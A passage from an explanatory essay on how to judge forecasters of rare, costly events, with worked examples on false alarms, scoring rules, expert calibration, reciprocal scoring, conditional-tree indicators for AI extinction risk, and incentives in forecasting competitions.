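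where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The false-alarm rate here is the share of harmless cases that get a warning. A more cautious warner lowers k, which raises both rates. Only a larger d′ can raise the detection rate without more false alarms.

*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) draws curves of this kind for two groups in forecasting tournaments that US intelligence sponsored. Superforecasters, whom Tetlock's team selected for their accuracy, have a d′ of 1.0, and regular forecasters have a d′ of 0.5. The curves only illustrate the trade-off, since the paper calls them hypothetical and both d′ values rough approximations.

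The next table takes three points from each curve and works out what they would cost a user when the base rate is 5%. The unit is the cost of one false alarm. If a miss costs 50 of these units, the average loss per case is

0.95 × false-alarm rate + 0.05 × 50 × (1 − detection rate).

| Policy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Loss if a miss costs 50 | Loss if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
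| Superforecasters, strict cutoff | 50% | 16% | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Superforecasters, middle cutoff | 84% | 50% | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Superforecasters, loose cutoff | 99% | 90% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Regular forecasters, strict cutoff | 50% | 31% | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| Regular forecasters, middle cutoff | 84% | 67% | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| Regular forecasters, loose cutoff | 99% | 96% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Always warn | 100% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
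| Never warn | 0% | 0% | 2.50 | 0.50 |

(With a d′ of 0.5, the 67% should be 69%, which makes almost no difference to the losses.)

When a miss carries a loss of 50, a user loses 1.40 per case with the superforecasters at their strictest and only 0.94 with the regular forecasters at their loosest, so she would be better off with the less skilled group. But that group barely improves on warning every time, which loses 0.95 and requires no forecaster. Superforecasters who chose the best cutoff for these losses would reduce the figure to 0.82. Their extra skill therefore reduces the loss by about 0.12 per case, much less than the 0.58 added by using their strictest cutoff instead of the best one.

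At the best cutoff, only 7% of their warnings would come true, compared with 14% at the strict cutoff. A user who judged them by that share would prefer the strict cutoff, even though it costs her 70% more. If a miss costs only 10, however, the strict cutoff is the best in the table, and a user would do better with no warnings at all than with the regular forecasters at any of their three cutoffs.

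A count of unfulfilled warnings therefore mostly reflects where the warner set the cutoff. To measure skill, a user also needs the detection rate, which she can combine with the false-alarm rate to calculate d′. A forecaster who detects half the events with a 16% false-alarm rate has the same skill as one who detects nearly all of them with a 90% false-alarm rate.

Tetlock and Mellers describe what happens when critics look at only one kind of error at a time. Critics blamed US intelligence for failing to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for reporting weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. An agency that has just missed a threat lowers its cutoff for issuing warnings, which produces false alarms and a reputation for crying wolf. It then raises the cutoff, which makes another miss more likely. These adjustments trade one kind of error for the other without making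 the agency any better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

### Taleb and Tetlock on the largest disasters

The tournaments asked about events that their organisers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, Tetlock's programme had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of various competitors. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, denies that we can learn anything useful about catastrophes from such success.

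*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) argued during the COVID-19 pandemic that a long run of small outbreaks is almost no guide to how bad the worst will be. Pandemic deaths are fat-tailed, which means that a few enormous outbreaks account for most of the total and the average of past outbreaks is a poor guide to the future. For risks that multiply and threaten survival, the paper therefore asks for "evidence of no harm" instead of evidence of harm. It also calls the superforecasting programme a "masquerade".

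Taleb's strongest argument is that the probability of a disaster and the expected damage are different quantities. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, state it as follows. Let K be some level of damage and P(K) the chance of exceeding it. The expected damage from events above K is

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term would equal the expected damage if every such event did exactly K damage. The integral adds the expected damage beyond K. If the chance of damage exceeding x is proportional to 1/x^α above K, and α is greater than 1, the expected damage is K × P(K) × α/(α − 1). A smaller α means a fatter tail.

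Take a 2% chance of an epidemic that kills more than a million people. If α is 3, the expected number of deaths from such epidemics is 30,000. If α is 1.1, it is 220,000. Two forecasters could both say 2%, both be right, and still disagree sevenfold about how much is at stake. Taleb and his co-authors put α for pandemics well below 1, which makes the expected damage infinite on paper. (An epidemic can't kill more people than there are, so the true figure is finite, but past outbreaks can't pin it down.)

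The conclusion that being good at predicting the probability gives "no information" about the damage goes too far. As long as the shape of the tail stays the same, doubling P(K) doubles the expected damage, so an accurate probability supplies one of the two factors that multiply to give expected damage. It can still mislead when the shape also changes. For instance, if a distribution becomes more skewed, fewer events may exceed K, but those that do may be much larger.

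Tetlock and colleagues' best reply starts from a concession by Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, who admit that some risk claims are frivolous, as some lawsuits are, and limit their precautions to multiplying, systemic risks. Somebody still has to decide which claims of that kind are frivolous, and Tetlock and colleagues argue that this is a judgment of probability whether or not anyone states a number. Without it, they argue, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a technology, and they give genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as examples. An infinite expected loss doesn't help with this decision, because it would justify any affordable precaution against every hazard that has one, and a government that can't afford them all still has to choose.

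They concede in return that nobody had tested whether superforecasters can judge extreme risks, and they expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer.

Taleb and his co-authors ask what practical difference it makes if a forecaster refines the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the chance of a pandemic the next year had risen from 1% to 10%. Each group is probably right about its own example, since few decisions depend on whether a risk is 15% or 17%, but many precautions against a pandemic would be worth taking at 10% and not at 1%.

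Someone deciding whether to heed a warning of catastrophe needs a rough probability and an estimate of the loss. A forecaster's tournament record is some evidence of how well they judge probabilities, at least for events that aren't too rare, but it can't show whether they have judged the size of the disaster correctly.

### "I made the right mistake"

People whose warnings don't come true often say that it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock tested this defence in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which covers 82,361 forecasts made over two decades by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). When their forecasts were wrong, some of these experts said that they had made "the right mistake". According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted a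 talk by Tetlock, he later heard the same defence from experts on the Iraq War.

The defence can be tested. If experts overpredicted a danger because missing it would have been worse, they should do better under a score that penalises misses more heavily than false alarms. Tetlock therefore adjusted the scores for such value judgements. Tetlock and Mellers, citing the book, describe the result as a measure weighted by how much people care about avoiding each kind of error.

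The experts who most needed the adjustment were those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain the world with one big idea. They forecast less accurately than foxes, who draw on many ideas. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of his book, reports that none of his attempts to adjust the scores for this defence closed the gap. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary, *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that extreme optimists and extreme pessimists lowered the hedgehogs' average, and that no logical correction removed the deficit. Giving hedgehogs partial credit for near misses narrowed the gap, but only implausibly large credits eliminated it.

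The adjustment understandably could not vindicate the whole group, because optimists who keep predicting improvements that never come can hardly claim to have erred on the side of caution. Some individual pessimists may still have been worth heeding, and the questions were about political and economic trends, not rare catastrophes.

The high cost of a miss justifies acting on a low probability, not overstating it, but a careless adjustment rewards overstatement. Suppose a user multiplies the Brier penalty by 50 whenever the event happens, to show how much she hates misses. A forecaster who believes that the probability is q would then get her best expected score by stating

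p = 50q / (50q + 1 − q).

If she believes the probability is 2%, she scores best, on average, by saying 50.5%. Weighting low decision thresholds more heavily, as described earlier, favours cautious users without rewarding exaggeration.

Tschoegl and Armstrong defend the hedgehogs on different grounds. Users want to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one, and people with extreme views help show that range. They half-seriously suggest asking four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog, then calculating the mean and standard deviation of the six forecasts. Tschoegl, who once forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, saw fund managers do something similar. He also found that clients ignored forecasters who called an outcome unlikely but worth thinking about, so a hedgehog has to sound convinced to be listened to.

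That is a good reason to keep listening to a pessimist with a poor record, since he may raise a danger the user overlooked, but not to believe his probabilities. The spread of those six forecasts also depends on which extremists the user chose to ask, so it is a doubtful measure of risk.

### When false alarms cost trust

Besides wasting a precaution, a false alarm may make people ignore the next warning. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives a first-person example. In 2024 its author dismissed worries about Joe Biden's mental decline, partly because similar worries in 2020 and 2022 had seemed unfounded. The essay puts an old man's chance of developing dementia at about 4% a year, so two years without checking should have raised the estimated probability by about 8 percentage points, whether or not the earlier warnings had been right.

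Studies of tornado warnings point in both directions on whether false alarms make the public less responsive. It is therefore useful to know how strong the effect would have to be before it changed a decision. Let f be the future harm from the trust that one false alarm destroys. By the earlier rule for false alarms that cost more than the precaution itself, a warning is worth giving when

p > (C + f)/(L + f).

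In the village, C is 1 and L is 100. Suppose one real attack will come before trust recovers, and each false alarm means fewer villagers turn out for that attack and so prevent less of the damage. If each false alarm lowers the share of damage prevented by one percentage point, f is 1% of 99, or 0.99.

| Fall in response per false alarm | Threshold for warning | False alarms worth having per real attack |
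|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 99 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1.1% | 90 |
| 1 percentage point | 2.0% | 50 |
| 5 percentage points | 5.7% | 17 |

Even the strongest effect in the table leaves the threshold below 6%. Lost trust is therefore a reason to warn less readily, but not to wait until the danger is likely. A miss can also destroy trust, and if m is the resulting harm, the threshold falls to (C + f)/(L + f + m).

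Villagers who stop listening to their lookout after two false alarms are also overreacting. If he calls "wolf" whenever he sees a 5% chance of one, two false alarms should raise the odds that he is unreliable by a factor of only 1.1. He could make this clearer by saying "5%" instead of "wolf". Separately, some of his alarms may look false only because the villagers scared the wolf away, which makes his record harder to judge.

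### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Critics of people who warn about the dangers of AI say that these advocates raised alarms about earlier models that turned out to be harmless, so their later warnings deserve less attention. The essay on anti-caution arguments discusses a version of this argument that opponents used against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of very large models. The opponents said advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then about those trained with 10²⁴, had been wrong both times, and were now worrying about even larger ones.

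The essay compares this objection to a patient faulting his doctor for ordering a test that found nothing. Calling for a test doesn't mean predicting that it will find something. If a test costs a thousandth of the harm it could prevent, it is worth doing whenever the chance that it will prevent that harm is above 0.1%, and people who call for such tests should expect most of them to find nothing.

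Several of the supposed false alarms did not predict catastrophe. OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misinformation and other misuse, not human extinction. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, which can't be proved wrong before 2043.

The critics still have a point. Some campaigners proposed strict controls on models no larger than ones already in public use, and these proposals look too cautious in hindsight. The comparison with the doctor also assumes that AI, like a drug, must become dangerous at some level. The essay defends this assumption by arguing that it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. Someone who rejects that premise can fairly count each harmless generation of models as evidence for her view, but only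 to the extent that the advocates had predicted harm from that generation.

Advocates in the same movement can give very different probabilities of disaster. If an advocate gave a 2% chance of disaster to each of five generations of models, her estimates implied a 90% chance that all five would pass without one. For an advocate who gave 50% each time, that chance was only 3%, so she should have lost most of her credibility when no disaster came. A critic who wants to judge advocates by their record has to ask each of them for a number, and shouldn't blame the one who said 2% for the failed warnings of the one who said 50%.

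## How can skill be judged when the costly event is rare or has never happened?

Erin and Frank are forecasting a series of possible disasters. Erin gives each a 5% chance and Frank gives each 1%. A user with a decision threshold of 2% would take precautions if she believed Erin and wait if she believed Frank. If Erin is right, how many forecasts would it take to show that?

Each outcome shifts the odds between them. When a disaster happens, the odds that Erin is the better forecaster rise by a factor of 0.05/0.01, or 5. When it doesn't, they fall by a factor of 0.95/0.99, or 0.96. In logarithms, where multiplying becomes adding, the average shift per question is

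0.05 × ln(5) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.0805 − 0.0392 = 0.0413.

Odds of 20 to 1 are ln(20), or 3.00, on this scale, so a user who starts with even odds can expect to reach 20 to 1 in Erin's favour after about 73 independent questions (3.00/0.0413). The table gives the results of the same calculation for other pairs of forecasts that differ by a factor of five.

| True chance | Rival's forecast | Average shift per question | Questions for 20 to 1 | Events expected among them |
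|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.176 | 17 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.0413 | 73 | 3.6 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.00406 | 740 | 3.7 |
| 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.000405 | 7,400 | 3.7 |

When two forecasters' probabilities differ fivefold, it takes between three and four events to show which forecaster is right, however rare the events are. If a disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and the forecasters answer one question about it a year, the user will wait about 740 years for that many events.

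Even that is optimistic, because 73 questions give only an even chance of reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of Erin. There is a 2% chance that none of the 73 disasters happens, and the odds would then be 20 to 1 in favour of Frank. The user needs well over 200 questions to have a nine-in-ten chance of reaching 20 to 1 for Erin.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistent accuracy from lucky guesses. That tournament took nine months to reach that number. But most tournament questions are about events that could easily go either way, so 100 questions about rare disasters would reveal much less about a forecaster's skill.

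### Related questions and lucky winners

The calculation assumes the questions are independent. Suppose ten of them are about bank failures this year, each for a different bank. One financial crisis could bring down all ten banks. A user who counted the failures separately would multiply the odds in Erin's favour by 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, even though a single crisis caused them all.

When questions come in groups of m and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of r, a standard correction divides the total number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r to estimate the equivalent number of independent questions. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so about 270 questions are equivalent to 73 independent ones.

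Picking the top scorer from a crowd makes it even harder to tell skill from luck. Suppose that a stock market crash comes in one of the next 20 years, and each of 200 commentators names a year at random. About ten will name the right one, and television programmes will invite those ten. Even odds of skill are a bad starting point for judging them. Suppose instead that only one commentator in a hundred has real foresight, and that a correct call is 20 times as likely from someone who has it as from someone who is guessing. The chance that a commentator who was right has foresight is then only 20/(20 + 99), or 17%. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) therefore defines skill as consistently strong performance over many questions. A user can also choose the top scorer on one set of questions and test her on another.

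A good average score may also hide bad forecasts of small probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the Brier score gives too much weight to questions with high base rates. In a tournament that mixes common and rare events, a forecaster could therefore have the best Brier score even if all her small probabilities were wrong by a factor of five.

### Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened

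With so few disasters to learn from, it is tempting to look only at those and ask who saw them coming. After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. (Italy's supreme court later cleared the scientists.)

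*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that judging forecasters only on the occasions when the event happened favours anyone who always predicts calamity. With yes-or-no events, this is easy to see: a lookout who shouts "wolf" every day is right every time a wolf comes. The effect is less obvious when people forecast a quantity, such as the size of a flood, so Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases.

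Each outcome in the simulation is the sum of a signal that a good forecaster can see and unpredictable noise. The outcomes average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, and the signal accounts for a third of their variance. The perfect forecaster knows the signal. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, so he always predicts zero. The extremist knows the signal too, but always adds 2.5 to it.

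The table gives the mean squared error of their predictions and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of their full probability distributions. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every level that the outcome might exceed. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | Weighted CRPS, all cases |
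|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases, but on the top 5% of outcomes he beats a forecaster who knows everything knowable. Those outcomes average about 2.1, while the signal behind them averages 0.7, because most of what made them extreme was noise. The fully informed forecaster is therefore about 1.4 too low on average, while the extremist is about 1.1 too high.

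When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong enough, the perfect forecaster also scored better than the extremist on the extreme outcomes. So the extremist's advantage depends on events being hard to predict, as financial crises and earthquakes are.

The same reversal appeared in forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. One model assumed that the economy behaved the same way over time, and another allowed its behaviour to change. Four quarters ahead, the flexible model had the better (lower) CRPS over the whole period (0.329 against 0.359), but the rigid model looked better in the worst tenth of quarters (0.870 against 0.970). When only quarters with extreme inflation were scored, all four models in the study absurdly seemed to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter.

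There is some evidence that this happens to human forecasters too. Lerch and colleagues cite Denrell and Fang's study of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, in which those who predicted extreme outcomes better tended to predict worse overall.

The remedy is to score every case, including those in which nothing happened. A user who cares most about extremes can still give them more weight, as long as the weights don't depend on what happened. The weighted CRPS in the last column counts only the Brier scores for levels above 1.64, but it counts them in all 10,000 cases. It ranks the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last by a wide margin. In the growth forecasts, such a score also restored the flexible model's lead over the rigid one. Sorting cases by forecast is equally safe, for example by taking every case with a 5% forecast and checking how often the event happened.

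Weighted scores remove the reward for always predicting disaster, but they don't make up for having few or no disasters to learn from. In further simulations with 100 observations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores did not consistently identify the better forecast more often than ordinary scores did. If no outcome passes a high threshold, the weighted score favours whoever gave the lowest probability of passing it, even if the true risk was higher. For the same reason, Frank will be ahead of Erin on the Brier and log scores until the first disaster happens.

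### Test questions with known answers

When disasters are too rare to judge forecasters by, they can be tested on other questions. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he and two colleagues proposed in 1988, does this for scientists and engineers. Government agencies and others have commissioned studies that use the model on subjects such as ice sheets and invasive carp.

Colson and Cooke (2017) describe the procedure in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Each expert states her uncertainty about the quantities the study is meant to estimate, typically by giving 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. She does the same for some calibration questions from her field, whose answers she doesn't know but the researchers know or will soon find out. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, panels of 4 to 21 experts answered between 7 and 17 calibration questions. The researchers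 then give each expert two scores.

The calibration score tests whether the true answers fell where the expert said they would. Her three percentiles create four ranges, to which she gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If pᵢ is the probability for range i and sᵢ is the share of the N true answers that fell in it, the discrepancy is

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

Her score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would have a discrepancy at least this large by chance. Statisticians calculate it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, an expert scores 0.83 if one answer falls below her 5th percentile, one above her 95th and four in each of the two middle ranges. She scores 0.002 if three fall below, three above and two in each middle range, because six of the ten answers are then outside her 90% ranges.

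The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, compared with a flat one over an interval that covers every expert's answers. Her weight in the combined forecast is then

weight ∝ calibration × information if her calibration is above a cutoff, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score. Even if the overconfident expert in the example had twice her colleague's information score, the colleague would still get about 230 times her weight.

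This kind of filtering is needed because fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert elicitation*).

Colson and Cooke tested performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them. In each study, they set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand if the two were equally good. The score was calibration multiplied by information. Performance-weighted forecasts had about twice the information of equally weighted ones, but only about 75% of the calibration score.

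Colson and Cooke consider that loss of calibration small, since experts on the same panel often differ in calibration by a factor of ten thousand. But a user who fears an extreme outcome may not want narrower ranges if they make calibration even slightly worse. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report a 58% improvement in prediction error with performance weights, against 29% with equal weights. Those figures are for the middle of the forecast distribution, so they don't help a user concerned with its extremes.

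Other researchers have found weaker results. Robert Clemen left out one calibration question at a time and predicted its answer using weights based on the others. Performance weights did better than equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. In two later analyses, which Colson and Cooke also review, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one but not the other.

Cooke replies that testing his method by leaving out one question at a time is biased against it. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If you remove one tail, the 80% expert gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast for heads becomes 68%. The removed tail then gets a probability of 32%, compared with 50% under equal weights. The objection is sound, but Cooke invented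 the method he is defending. Colson and Cooke also note that different researchers' programs give inconsistent results.

Cooke also rejects the usual practice of averaging Brier scores over questions. A forecaster who says 50% for each of 100 coin tosses gets the same Brier score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, so her Brier score alone is not a good way to judge her. This matters less when comparing forecasters, because a rival who had noticed the coin's bias would get a better score.

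More basically, the classical model's few calibration questions reveal little about an expert's skill at judging rare disasters. Ten questions will produce, on average, only 0.5 answers above a good expert's 95th percentile. They can expose an expert whose ranges are much too narrow, but they can't test whether a one-in-a-thousand risk is really one in a hundred. The calibration score also penalizes high and low surprises equally, although an engineer building a flood wall cares far more about high water. And users have to assume that skill on the calibration questions carries over to the questions they care about. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, add that the method is fairly demanding to carry out.

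### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Some questions won't have an answer in time to be useful, or ever. For example, nobody can observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 under a policy the government didn't adopt. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for the largest risks because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly.

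In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to reward careful forecasting of events that are rare or have never happened. They recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully, her best strategy is usually to do the same and report what she finds.

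Their first study tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities for June 30th, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second (the reciprocal group) prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group prizes by lottery. They measured error relative to the control group's average, in units of its standard deviation, so more negative numbers are better. The median was −0.53 in the accuracy group, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the control group. The difference between the accuracy and reciprocal groups was well within what chance could produce. The superforecasters did better than both, at −0.87.

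This shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as a prize for accuracy when they are trying to match a skilled panel. It isn't evidence about small probabilities, because the main measure used only each person's 50th percentile. A secondary measure added the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and the reciprocal group did slightly worse on it than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61). But that measure was the squared distance of each percentile from the true value, so a forecaster could improve her expected score by giving the same number for all five. We therefore can't use it to tell which group judged the extremes better.

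In the second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records were working in August 2020. They estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

Both teams may have been wrong in the same way, however. The forecasters' median for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and there were almost 317,000 by the end of September. Karger and colleagues compared the policy ranking with later research and found a mixed picture. The forecasters rated bans on gatherings of more than 50 people among the least effective policies, as later research did. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several later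 studies found only weak evidence for such orders. (The order in the tournament was stricter than most real ones.)

Agreement can also arise without much research. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who each win a prize if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say 0, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no one would gain by changing their answer alone. The researchers propose including at least one person who is known to do the research, so that the others can win only by doing it too.

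A forecaster who disagrees with everyone else presents a harder problem. In the researchers' model, she cares about being right with strength α and about the prize with strength π, and does best by reporting

f = (α × her own estimate + π × what she expects the others to say)/(α + π).

If she believes that the chance of a disaster is 5% but expects everyone else to say 1%, and α equals π, she will report 3%. If she cares only about the prize, she will report 1%. Karger and colleagues argue that she has little reason to expect the others to be biased if they have good records. But nobody has a good record on disasters that have never happened, and a user who fears one especially needs to hear from the lone forecaster who has noticed something. The researchers' answer, large teams, works well when she has noticed a fact, such as an untranslated article. If each of 50 people on the other team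 has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help less when everyone has the same facts and she interprets them differently.

### Finding skilled forecasters sooner

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* recommends proxy scoring as a faster way to identify good forecasters. Proxy scoring compares each forecast with the crowd's combined forecast instead of waiting for the outcome, and it is faster because it removes the luck in individual outcomes. If the crowd says 5%, one question is enough to rank Erin above Frank, while scoring against outcomes would take about 73. But a single question will rank Frank first if the crowd wrongly says 1%, and more questions of the same kind will reinforce that error.

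Proxy scores are therefore most useful where outcomes have shown that the crowd is accurate, and crowds have had little chance to prove their accuracy on very small probabilities. In their dispute with Taleb, Tetlock and colleagues conceded that even superforecasters were untested on extreme risks.

Researchers are also trying to find skilled forecasters sooner. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, use tests that don't require waiting for events. Tetlock's *Vita* lists a 2025 paper with Atanasov and Karger whose title claims that "full accuracy scoring" speeds up the discovery of skilled forecasters. Faster discovery would help a user build a good panel, but a forecaster who is better than her peers at ordinary questions may still be wrong by a factor of ten about a one-in-a-thousand risk.

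### Early indicators of a distant event

A user can look for better questions instead of better forecasters. If a disaster may be decades away, some earlier event might show whose view of it is closer to the truth. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find such events for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction and named events that would change it substantially. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that another event had already happened. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what probability they would give to extinction if the event did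 or didn't happen.

The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how far the forecaster expects the answer to move her estimate. Suppose that she puts the chance of a disaster at 1%. Indicator A has a 10% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 5%. Indicator B has a 0.1% chance and would raise it to 50%. For her probabilities to be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 0.56% if A doesn't happen and to 0.95% if B doesn't. The average size of the shift is then

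A: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.8 percentage points

B: 0.001 × 49 + 0.999 × 0.049 = 0.1 percentage points.

A is about eight times as informative as B by this simple measure, even though B would be far more shocking. McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate measure and expressed it as a percentage of the maximum possible.

They compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, their questions were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. Theirs were eleven times as informative among later questions, but that difference was not statistically significant.

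The top question, which scored 6.3%, asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The second, at 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would take away basic freedoms from many people in some country by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for more than a year. The best platform question scored 0.28%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, which don't choose their questions for this purpose.

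The factor of nine is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight forecasters, all relatively sceptical about the danger. The experts, who were much more worried, found questions about whether developers had made AI systems safe more informative than the superforecasters did. McCaslin and colleagues add that the task was unusually hard because it required quick judgments of low probabilities over long periods.

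The scores also depend entirely on what people say they would think later. Nobody will know until at least 2030 whether they change their minds as they predicted. A forecaster who expects to be alarmed by some event may find reasons to stay calm if it happens.

An indicator can help rank forecasters only if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose one person gives extinction a 0.1% chance and another gives it 20%, but they agree on the probability of each indicator that resolves before 2030. The outcomes of those indicators won't favour either forecaster, however much they change both people's minds. Even when their forecasts of the indicators differ, accuracy on them is evidence about the long-run estimates only if the two kinds of judgment are connected.

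### What each substitute measures

None of these methods, as researchers have used them, takes account of what errors cost the user.

| Method | Standard of comparison | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Classical model | Known answers to other questions in the field | General skill at stating uncertainty |
| Reciprocal scoring | Another team's median | Agreement with skilled forecasters |
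| Proxy scoring | The crowd's combined forecast | Agreement with the crowd |
| Conditional trees | The forecaster's own expected change of mind | A question worth asking, in her view |

The classical model would be the easiest to adapt. Suppose a dam's owner has a decision threshold of 5%. She could ask experts for the chance that the year's highest flood passed a dangerous level at each of several hundred other sites, then rank them by regret at 5%. That would measure the value of their advice on the test questions. She would still have to assume that this value carries over to her own dam, but she would no longer be rewarding experts for precision she can't use.

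Reciprocal and proxy scores are harder to convert, because a user can't calculate regret without an outcome. She could check whether the forecaster's estimate and the group's fall on the same side of her threshold, but that would only tell her whether both would have led her to the same action.

The value of information to a user depends on her threshold, because an answer is worth something to her only if it could change what she does. In the example with indicators A and B, her estimate starts at 1%, so she waits for now if her threshold is higher than that. If an indicator with probability P would raise her estimate to q, above her threshold t, knowing the answer is worth P × (q − t) × L, where L is the loss that her precaution prevents. The table uses L = $1 million.

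| Indicator | Average shift in her estimate | Value at a 2% threshold | Value at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10% likely, raises estimate to 5%) | 0.8 points | $3,000 | $0 |
| B (0.1% likely, raises estimate to 50%) | 0.1 points | $480 | $400 |

A user with a 10% threshold should prefer B, even though A is eight times as informative, because nothing she could learn from A would make her act.

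These values also hold only if the precaution still works once the answer is known. That assumption is a serious problem for the top question in the conditional trees study. Forecasters would learn a great deal about the risk of extinction from large-scale deaths caused by AI, but a user who wanted to prevent those deaths would have had to act earlier.

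## What goes wrong when forecasters know how they are ranked or care about the decision?

A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters want a good average score. Some would rather finish first, and others care more about what the user decides. Even a forecaster with neither motive can have a misleading record, because a user who acts on a warning may prevent the event.

### Why a prize for first place rewards gambling

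A prize for the top rank rewards exaggeration even when the score is proper. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) show this in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* with a case like the following. Two forecasters compete on one question, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. One believes that the event has an 80% chance and expects her rival to say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80%.

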